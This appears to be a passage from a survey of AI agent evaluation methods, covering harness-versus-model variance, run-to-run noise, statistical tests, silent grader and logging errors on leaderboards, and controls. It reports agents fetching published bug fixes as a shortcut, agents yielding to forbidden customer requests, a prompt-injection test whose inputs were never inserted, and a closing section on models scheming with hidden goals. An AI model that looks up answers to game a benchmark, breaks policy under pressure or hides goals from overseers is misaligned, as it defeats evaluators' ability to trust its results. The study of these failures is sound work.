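Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran three models in three harnesses of increasing complexity, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two runs each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance between the nine average scores and the model for about 3%, almost the reverse of Bulut's result. The results probably differ mainly because Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on another leaderboard, whereas Bulut's data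 included both weak and strong models. Using similar models makes the model's share small from the start, but their claim is limited to such models, which makes it easier to defend.

They concede that public data "do not isolate which harness components drive the variance", because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets. Their own experiment doesn't isolate the components either, because the second harness differed from the first in its context, tools, error messages, retries and output checks all at once.

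Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that separating the model from the harness is artificial for someone choosing an agent, since customers buy the complete agent. But the separation matters when a leaderboard presents its scores as a ranking of models. Disclosure has limits, because a company may not want to publish details that give it an advantage, and even a complete card can't show which of the listed differences mattered. Disclosure would still improve on current records. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model name for only 61 of the 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and had to work out the harness from the submission's name.

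## Is the difference larger than the difference between two identical runs?

An agent's score can vary between runs even when nobody changes anything, so even a complete description of two harnesses can't show which is better. Suppose the shop installs a new harness and its agent's score rises from 60% to 64%. A rerun of the old agent, with its original harness and the same model and tasks, might also score 64%. Most published comparisons of harnesses don't include such a rerun.

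### Why identical runs differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one, but the text can still vary between runs because rounding errors depend on the server's hardware and on how the server groups requests. A tiny error can decide between two almost equally likely tokens. Runs can also differ because tools respond at different speeds.

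Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced how a difference between two identical runs grows. They gave the model Qwen3-32B the same task twice at temperature zero, a repair to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

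One study ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, repeating each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores more consistent overall, and in one harness it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

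Individual tasks change more than the total does. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail in two runs that were identical at that stage, again at temperature zero. Most such changes cancel out. If a share f of N tasks changes and each change is equally likely to go either way, the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of

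$$\sqrt{f/N}$$

With 13% of outcomes changing, that is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445.

Publishing the best of several runs makes this noise look like an improvement, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against this practice. The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' data was 1.5 points. At that level, the best of ten identical runs will be about 2.3 points above the average.

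### Three harnesses, with reruns

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used reruns to judge how much a harness matters. They ran seven models in three production harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in a set of the 45 hardest and another of 447, of which they could score 445. All seven models attempted the hard set and four attempted the larger one. The table gives the tasks passed on the hard set, with reruns after the commas:

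| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

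No harness was best throughout. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks (11 percentage points) in the first run, but in the second run all three harnesses passed 24 tasks each.

On the hard set, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of the outcomes, the same as rerunning an identical setup. Changing the model altered 26%. The agents also edited much the same files whether the harness changed or the run was repeated. A harness that was reliably better at certain tasks should win those tasks again in a second run. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which two harnesses had different outcomes on the same task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in seven.

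On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The average difference was small even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code adds editing tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of old messages.

There were two clear exceptions, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's episodes, and 33 failed. Raising the limit increased its passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 of 146, though that gain could be chance (p = 0.08). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode was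 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs, but the same pair was less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

Costs differed more than scores, but again only with some models. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard set, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resent the growing history.

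Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found an even larger difference on command-line tasks, where one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Part of the difference may come from how each harness counts tokens. They also cite published results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness with 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in another with 256.9 million.

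Liu and Han discarded their early runs, in which agents could use the internet. In 312 of 439 episodes with DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%), the agent fetched the published fix for the bug it was supposed to repair, compared with only 4 of 445 episodes with Claude models. Those 312 episodes passed 96% of the time, so the runs partly measured how well an agent could look up the answer. A comparison of models would therefore have been badly biased, and rerunning it would have repeated the bias. Liu and Han blocked network access and started again.

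### A paired test on 45 tasks

Suppose two harnesses attempt the same 45 tasks and get different outcomes on six. The other 39 tasks don't favour either harness. If the two were equally good, each of the six would be equally likely to favour either one, like six tosses of a coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

$$p_{6\text{-}0} = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^6} \approx 0.03 \qquad\qquad p_{5\text{-}1} = 2 \times \frac{1 + 6}{2^6} \approx 0.22$$

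The 1 is the number of ways to get no tails, the 6 is the number of ways to get exactly one, and the factor of 2 is there because either harness could win. A 6-0 split is a lead of 13 points and is just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Equally good harnesses would produce a split at least as uneven as 5-1 more than one time in five, even though the resulting 9-point lead would look impressive on a leaderboard.

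Pairing the results by task makes the test much more sensitive. If the 6-0 split came from scores of 24 and 18, a standard test that ignored which tasks each harness passed would give a p-value of about 0.20. It would treat differences in task difficulty as noise, even though both harnesses ran the same tasks.

A statistically significant result from a single run can still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode (p = 0.024 after correcting for three pairwise comparisons). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. McNemar's test also treats tasks as independent, so it can't account for a problem that affects many tasks in one run, such as an overloaded server.

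### Finding no difference, and showing that it is small

In their first runs with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each passed 17 of the 45 hard tasks. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −11 to +11 points, so the tie didn't show that the two harnesses are equally good with this model. On the larger set, mini-SWE-agent was 9 points ahead.

A test may find no significant difference only because it has too few tasks. To show that a difference is small, an evaluator can use the same check as for the factory models, which requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside a margin such as 5 points. The interval leaves 5% on each side, so if the true difference were at or beyond the margin, the check would pass at most about 5% of the time. On the larger set, 8 of the 12 differences between two harnesses running the same model were within 5 points. The average difference between Claude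 Code and mini-SWE-agent was within 2 points, but an average over four models can hide opposite effects in individual models.

Liu and Han set the margin at 10 points and reduced it to 5 after running the larger set. Choosing a margin late is normally a bad sign, but the smaller margin made their claim harder to support.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, no difference of any size gives 80% power. Even if one harness wins every task on which the two disagree, the result is significant only if there are at least six such tasks (five give p = 0.06), and two runs often disagree on fewer. A true difference of 13 points would be detected only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the two harnesses disagree on about 62. A split of 40 to 22 is then significant, although the lead is only 4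 points, and the test has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 5 points.

### Three attempts at one task are not three tasks

Running every task several times reduces the random variation between runs, but it doesn't add tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 15 tasks three times each and passes 60% of the 45 attempts. The standard error is 7.3 percentage points if the attempts are independent, and 12.6 if the three attempts at a task always have the same result.

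Real attempts are somewhere in between, and resampling by task accounts for this without a formula. The evaluator draws 15 tasks at random from the 15, allowing repeats, and keeps all three attempts at each task together. They calculate the score, repeat the process thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two harnesses, they keep both harnesses' attempts at each task together and calculate the difference in score each time.

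Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 software projects. Each request built on the code the agent had already written, and each agent attempted every chain eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of its 2,240 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent would give an interval of about 65% to 69%. But attempts at the same chain are alike, and so are chains from the same project, so Cuadron and Gupta resampled whole projects and got an interval of 61% to 72%.

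This correction can remove most of the apparent winners. Wang and colleagues compared five harnesses on medical tasks, averaging three runs of each task before resampling the tasks. The confidence interval for the best harness's lead over the runner-up excluded zero in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type.

More reruns help if the question is which agent does better on a particular set of tasks. If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and Δ is the true difference, the number of runs that each agent needs for 80% power is

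$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 for 1 point. But even 36 runs can't show that the same agent would win on different tasks, so the evaluator needs more tasks to test that.

### One success in k tries, or k successes

Repeated runs can also show how dependable an agent is. The optimistic counterpart of τ-bench's pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, is pass@k, the chance that at least one does. With n attempts at a task and c successes, the estimate is

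$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 96%, compared with 54% for pass^2.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both statistics for two of their agents:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

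If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five tries and fewer than 1% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because DeepSWE-preview nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. For the remaining 37% or so, five attempts would include both successes and failures.

Identical runs can get similar total scores while solving different tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs that scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

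The choice of statistic can also change a ranking. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, GPT-6 Astra completed an average of 53.2% of chains per attempt and GLM-5.3 completed 51.2%. But GLM-5.3 completed 76.1% of chains at least once in eight attempts, compared with 63.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Success in at least one of eight attempts matters only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. The shop's customers get a single attempt each, so the shop should care more about the average and about pass^k.

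### How much does the harness matter?

Other comparisons have found much larger gaps than most of Liu and Han's. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses on software repairs. *Harness-Bench* also tested seven, on a mix of office and software work. Bjarnason and colleagues used two harnesses, although they were mainly studying reruns.

| Comparison | Tasks | Runs of each combination | Largest gap within one model |
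|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 1 | 8 points |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 445 | 1 or 2 | 9 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 350 | 3 | 24 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 10 | 29 points |
| *Harness-Bench* | 274 | 1 | 39 points |

Variation between single runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. Vats and Golev's 8-point gap has a 95% interval from 0 to 18. In *Harness-Bench*, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models. If seven identical harnesses had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best would beat the worst by about 4 points on average, so a gap of 5 is weak evidence of a real difference. But noise can't plausibly explain gaps of 24, 29 or 39 points.

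Some gaps may come from the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues tested one harness and one model with two adapters. With the basic adapter, the agent had to write out its changes in a strict format. 69% of its submissions were unusable, and it scored 19.3%. With the full adapter, the agent edited the files directly and the benchmark's software collected the changes, which raised the score to 71.2%. All seven harnesses in the main comparison used full adapters, so this difference doesn't explain the 24-point gap, but it could easily distort a less careful comparison.

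The largest gaps also depend on particular pairings of model and harness. The 39-point gap in *Harness-Bench* came from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 25.9 and 34.3 out of 100 in two harnesses and between 58 and 65 in the other five. Without those two harnesses, the gap is about 7 points. Zheng and colleagues' 24-point gap came from the weakest of their three models, and the gap was 10 points for each of the others. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, while DeepSWE-preview did slightly better in R2E-Gym, the harness its developers had used to train it. R2E-Gym also allowed only 100 tool calls, while nano-agent allowed 500.

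Many of these failures may have little to do with how well an agent solves problems. Wang and colleagues found that the share of episodes with any usable answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. OpenCode's cut-off responses fit the same pattern. These faults would still hurt a customer, but changing a setting may be enough to fix one.

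The type of task probably matters too. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of specialist biology analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% in three harnesses. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a more complex harness, using ten models. OpenCode helped less on software repairs as the models got stronger, but it could help the stronger models more on open-ended work, such as writing a whole program. Starace's gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA also came from a different kind of work, but the tools differed too.

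Liu and Han also tested spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, with only one model, and again found no clear differences between harnesses. Their main benchmark also leaves little room for harnesses to differ when the model is strong. Of the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three harnesses, it passed 358 in every harness and failed 15 in every harness, so results differed on only 18.

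Their results are good evidence that the choice among three mature coding harnesses usually matters little for software repairs, but not that it matters little for analyzing a biologist's data or doing a week of office work. A better test would run several strong models on long, open-ended tasks, in harnesses with equal tools and budgets, and repeat every pairing of model and harness.

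## What if the evaluation software itself fails without warning?

An instrument error is a fault in the code that grades, logs, prices or stores an evaluation. Rerunning an agent shows how much its score varies by chance, but seldom reveals this kind of error. For example, if the software skips the grader in some episodes and stores a zero for each, it will probably do the same in every rerun. Those zeros are plausible errors too, because they look exactly like the zeros from failed tasks.

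In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards for silent errors in the evaluation software by recalculating results from their published files, without running any agent. One is τ²-bench's leaderboard, and the other is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents on several benchmarks with shared software and publishes what each run cost. The audit found four errors, each of which produced a believable number. Carelessness about evaluation probably doesn't explain them, since HAL comes from the group behind *AI Agents That Matter*.

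### A grader that ran half the time

HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose harness lowers accuracy.

τ-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often finishes its work, sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never compares the databases and the software stores a zero. Only 51% of the Generalist's episodes reached the grader, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's.

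Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's own environment and graded the missing episodes by the usual rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the average gap. But the Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, down from eight, mostly by a few points. The averages tied in large part because it led by 10 or 11 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

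Most of the 13-point gain also came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent can pass those by leaving the database unchanged, so the corrected scores still include τ-bench's credit for doing nothing, though that credit now applies equally to both harnesses. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%. That smaller gain is reliable because the agent itself made the required change in all 23 newly passed episodes.

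### Costs counted twice

When a harness calls a model, the request passes through several layers of software. HAL's logging library could record the same call in two of them, with the same reply and token count. HAL added up every entry, so it reported exactly double the real token usage in 70 of 134 runs and the correct figure in 46.

The leaderboard listed one run with Claude Opus 4.1 at \$149.98, twice its real cost of \$74.99. Either price is believable for 50 airline tasks.

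Whether a call appeared twice depended on the harness and the model's provider, so the error inflated some agents' costs more than others'. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the recorded cost was correct for all ten runs in one harness but about twice the correct amount for most runs in the other two. Anyone who used these figures to compare agents at equal cost could have chosen the wrong one. HAL's team had removed the duplicate entries for a separate analysis of its logs, but not from the cost column.

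### The grader's actions in the agent's record

τ-bench finds the correct end state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference actions. It runs them with the same function that runs the agent's tools, which adds every action to a list. HAL stored that list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contains a complete and correct solution.

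A researcher who used these records to learn how agents solve problems would partly be studying the grader. Cutting off the end of each record doesn't remove all the reference actions, because in some episodes the harness logged the agent's closing message after the grader had run, which left those actions in the middle. Liu's first count checked only the ends of records, so it missed 73 episodes and gave about 65% instead of 68%.

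The same grading function can also produce wrong scores. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, scored 4,320 τ-bench episodes with a separate program after each conversation had ended. By then τ-bench had already graded the episode and left the reference solution in the database, so Chen's program found a correct database almost every time. The agents appeared to succeed in 94.3% of episodes, but when Chen replayed their actions on a clean database, the figure was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. τ-bench's own scores were unaffected because it reads the agent's database before resetting it.

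### Old records under new graders

When designers correct a grader, its new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. τ²-bench therefore has a command that grades saved trajectories again with the current code. Liu tried it on three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | What differed from the original grading | What the software or its release notes disclosed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code | Scores are not comparable across versions | One of 17 submissions moved from ninth place to joint fifth |
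| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | A list of the changes, without a warning about comparability | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The command rebuilt the wrong environment | Warnings about single tool calls, but no error | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer normally operates the phone, but τ²-bench also has a solo mode in which the agent uses the customer's tools itself. The re-grading command identifies solo recordings by the name of one agent. Four recordings came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command built an environment without the customer's tools. Every recorded use of those tools failed with a "not found" message, but the command carried on and graded a phone that had never received the repairs. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A recording from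 the agent with the recognised name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check was the cause.

Liu produced these four low scores by running the command and doesn't report finding similar ones on the leaderboard. The telecom case therefore shows a risk in re-grading old files, while the three HAL errors had already affected published results.

### Why the published numbers stayed

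Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had reproduced them and added notes to the website. In the notes, they explain that the costs are too high by varying amounts, and that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. They also tell users to remove the reference actions from the records.

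The numbers were still the same on 3 November. HAL had calculated each row of the leaderboard once and stored the result, so a repair to the code doesn't change an old score until somebody recalculates it. HAL's maintainers had archived the code in July and had not yet recalculated the costs. A note on a website doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the records, so Liu suggests putting a list of known errors inside the dataset. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to separate reports by 3 November, and a volunteer's repair for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

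Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects many more because other evaluations combine the same kinds of parts. This argument is based on how the software works, not on errors found in those evaluations, but it is fairly convincing because the search took only a few days and both leaderboards were well maintained.

### Test inputs that never arrived

An evaluation can also count a test that never took place. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a test of whether agents ignore misleading instructions in the material they read. Before each trial, the software was supposed to put a test input into an email, a file or a database, but it did so only if a free-text description of the location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning. The software counted all 43 trials, although 39 of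 the inputs were never inserted. In those 39 trials, the agent saw only the default content.

This makes a large difference to what the result can support. If an agent behaves correctly in all 43 trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/43} \approx 7\%$$

If only four of the trials were real, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%.

The software kept only overall percentages, so nobody could have found the fault from its results. Shaw found it by comparing the code with the test data, then wrote a replacement that requires an exact address for every input. The new software won't start if an address doesn't exist, or if the task would never lead the agent to read what is there. It also records each trial, and these records show that one model was given all 43 inputs and read 41.

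### Cases that must pass and cases that must fail

Laboratories test their instruments with controls, which are samples with known results, and an evaluator can test evaluation software the same way. A positive control is a case that must pass, such as a scripted episode in which the shop's agent returns the water bottle correctly. A negative control is a case that must fail, such as an episode on the same task in which the agent does nothing. If either gives the wrong result, the evaluator has to repair the software before testing any agent.

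Negative controls catch software that gives credit too easily. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that read a chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The evaluation marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score. *Position* (2026) describes another evaluation in which a mismatch between two programs caused every failed script to be recorded as a success. Running one script written to crash would have exposed the error.

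Positive controls can reveal an evaluator that marks correct answers as wrong. The first evaluator in *CatchBench* (2026), a test of methods for locating agents' failures, gave every method a score of zero. A control that already had the correct answers also scored zero, so the fault had to be in the evaluator, not just the difficulty of the problem.

A control has to run through the whole evaluation. If HAL's team had sent a correct solution straight to τ-bench's grader, it would have passed. The team would have seen the unexplained zero only by running the solution through the Generalist, which exits after its closing message.

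Chen combined three controls with five checks on the grader's side effects. The controls require that the reference solution passes, that an accepted alternative spelling passes, and that an agent fails if it does nothing or only says the right words. The other checks test, for example, whether grading an episode twice gives the same verdict and leaves the database unchanged. Chen then made 21 deliberately faulty versions of the grader and tried each on three sets of tasks. The fault clearly changed the grader's behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks caught 54 of those.

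All three misses involved a grader that hid its own error messages. The check for such errors found none and recorded itself as not applicable. Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the detection rate of 54 out of 57 is weak evidence of how well the checks would catch faults that nobody has thought of. In a further trial, none of the checks detected a grader that was too lenient about numbers.

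Checks can also fail silently. The personal-assistant system that Wu studied kept the code for its automatic checks in a configuration file. The program that ran them looked for the code under one field name, but 67 checks had theirs under another. For months, it ran empty code in place of those 67 checks and reported a pass each time, because empty code can't fail.

Wu discovered the fault when the operators added a new check, deliberately broke what it was meant to protect, and saw the check still pass. The same method exposed checks that searched the system's files for a certain piece of text and found it in their own code. Testing a check this way takes a few minutes, and without it operators can't distinguish a working check from one that tests nothing.

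Planting defects on purpose can show how much a check misses. Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven defects among 34 benchmark tools. One tool for booking a rental car left the end time out of the stored booking but included it in the success message. When they planted defects of their own, their checker missed most of them, usually because none of its trial calls triggered the fault. The 34 tools may therefore contain more than seven defects.

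### Four cheap checks

Controls test an evaluation before it runs. Liu proposes four figures or labels to publish with the results, each of which needs only a few lines of code:

| Check | What to publish | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Graded fraction | The share of episodes that reached the grader, with the rest counted separately | "30% success, 51% graded" next to the Generalist |
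| Cost from top-level calls | The cost from the outermost log entry for each call, and the ratio of all entries to outermost ones | A ratio of exactly 2 in 70 runs |
| Authorship | Whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took each logged action | Reference actions in the agent's record |
| Fixed grader version | The version of the grader and tasks behind each score, with a table of differences after any re-grade | Four telecom scores collapsing at once |

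τ²-bench already published a table of scores before and after the banking correction. Its version 2.0.0 also keeps old and new results on separate pages. For the telecom fault, Liu recommends that the command stop with an error when too many replayed tool calls give a different reply from the recorded one.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular software projects for training and evaluating agents. None of them reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to its main scores. How these runs are counted can change a score a lot. If an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20, its score is 40% with the crashes counted as failures and 50% without them. The paper also re-graded stored results under different reporting rules and found that the rule alone could change a score by up to 20.9 points, and sometimes reversed the order of leading models.

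### Is it necessary to read the logs?

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that pass rates can't support the conclusions people draw from them. A score can be too high because an agent found a shortcut, or too low because the harness lacked a tool. An agent can also take harmful actions on the way to a correct result. None of these problems is visible in a list of passes and fails.

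A review of logs from 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The reviewers started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They then used two LLM judges to look for faulty tasks and checked each one by hand. Nine tasks had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Leaving these tasks out raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

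The score rose from 20.8% to 40.0% because tasks were removed, so it doesn't mean the agents' ability doubled. The number of tasks passed barely changed, since 20.8% of 50 is 10.4 and 40.0% of 25 is 10.0. The agents had almost never passed the excluded tasks five times out of five, so removing them halved the number of tasks but took away few passes. The 40% is a fairer score for the sound tasks, but it doesn't show how agents would do on the other 25 if someone repaired them.

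The logs also showed a difference between two models that would matter to an airline choosing between them. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators would still need logs even with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks. Nobody can read millions of words of logs without using LLM judges, which make errors of their own, so Kirgis and colleagues suggest asking the judges narrow questions and testing their labels against people's on logs that weren't used to write the questions. This is reasonable, since judges are good at finding a specific event in a long record.

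A failed control shows that an evaluation is broken before anyone opens a log, so detailed logs are not strictly necessary for detecting a failure. But finding the cause usually takes detailed logs, and Liu could not have found the HAL errors without them. The logs also have to be accurate, and HAL's lists of actions were wrong in a way that a reader could easily miss.

### What benchmark papers disclose

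Outsiders can repeat an evaluation only if its designers publish enough detail. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to use.

They then checked 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones for single answers. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it reported the benchmark's version, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its software environment by a digital fingerprint. Several gave a version label, which can later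 point to different software.

The audit is a small pilot. One person scored each paper once, and for two papers had only the abstract and the project's online instructions. Some decisions were close, such as giving the AgentBench paper zero for cost although it stated the number of model calls. The agent papers scored 0.44 on the harness item, which doesn't apply to the older tests, so leaving it out would lower their average to 0.36. These figures don't support Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the item is part of the reason the agent papers' average is lower.

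### Do the losses multiply?

An evaluation can have faulty tasks, an unrealistic simulated customer and a poor grader all at once. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes multiplying the validity of the three stages. If task design keeps 70% of the valid signal, the simulation 80% and the grading 75%, the whole evaluation keeps at most

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a theorem, but recommends against basing any important decision on an evaluation whose product is 0.5 or less.

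The multiplication assumes that faults at different stages are independent. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, of which 30 are badly designed, 20 suffer from a mistake by the simulated customer and 25 get a wrong grade:

| How the faults are distributed | Tasks with no fault |
|---|---|
| Independently | 42 |
| On the same tasks as far as possible | 70 |
| Never two on the same task | 25 |

The product needn't be an upper limit when the stages share a bias, at least if validity means the share of sound tasks, although Caban maintains that it is. In this example, overlapping faults leave 70 sound tasks, more than the product implies. Overlap is also quite likely in practice, because a vague task description can mislead both the simulated customer and the grader.

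Even a correct count of sound tasks wouldn't show how far off the score is, or in which direction. HAL's skipped grading lowered the Generalist's score by 13 points, while the leftover reference solution raised the average in Chen's data by about 29 points.

The product is also hard to calculate. Caban measures grading by the agreement between raters, but three of the four benchmarks in the paper use a fixed rule, so they have no second rater to compare. The fourth has no published comparison between its grader and people. Caban therefore leaves the product blank for all four.

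Some of the other inputs are doubtful. The value for τ-bench's shop tasks, 0.62, comes from the do-nothing agent's 38% pass rate on the airline tasks, but that agent passed only 6% of the shop tasks. The value for SWE-bench Verified is based on better tests changing the rank of 41% of its agents, but that figure was for SWE-bench Lite. The figure for Verified was 24%.

When evaluators suspect several faults, it helps to measure each one in a way that lets them correct the score. For example, they can count the ungraded episodes or estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

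## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Controls, planted defects and estimates of a grader's error rate all need some cases with known answers. Open-ended research often has none, so experts may approve an agent's paper that is wrong. This matters most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a company may rely on the results when deciding whether to release a new model.

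### How careful review can still mislead

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to judge the next one. That research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The paper argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

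Some tasks lack clear criteria for a right answer. Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid or a program runs, but it is much harder to judge how much a laboratory honesty test shows about a stronger model in real use, and nobody can safely find out by releasing a dangerous model. Experts can be wrong about such questions for a long time. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led physicists to give up the idea. A company that wrongly judged a dangerous model to be safe might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

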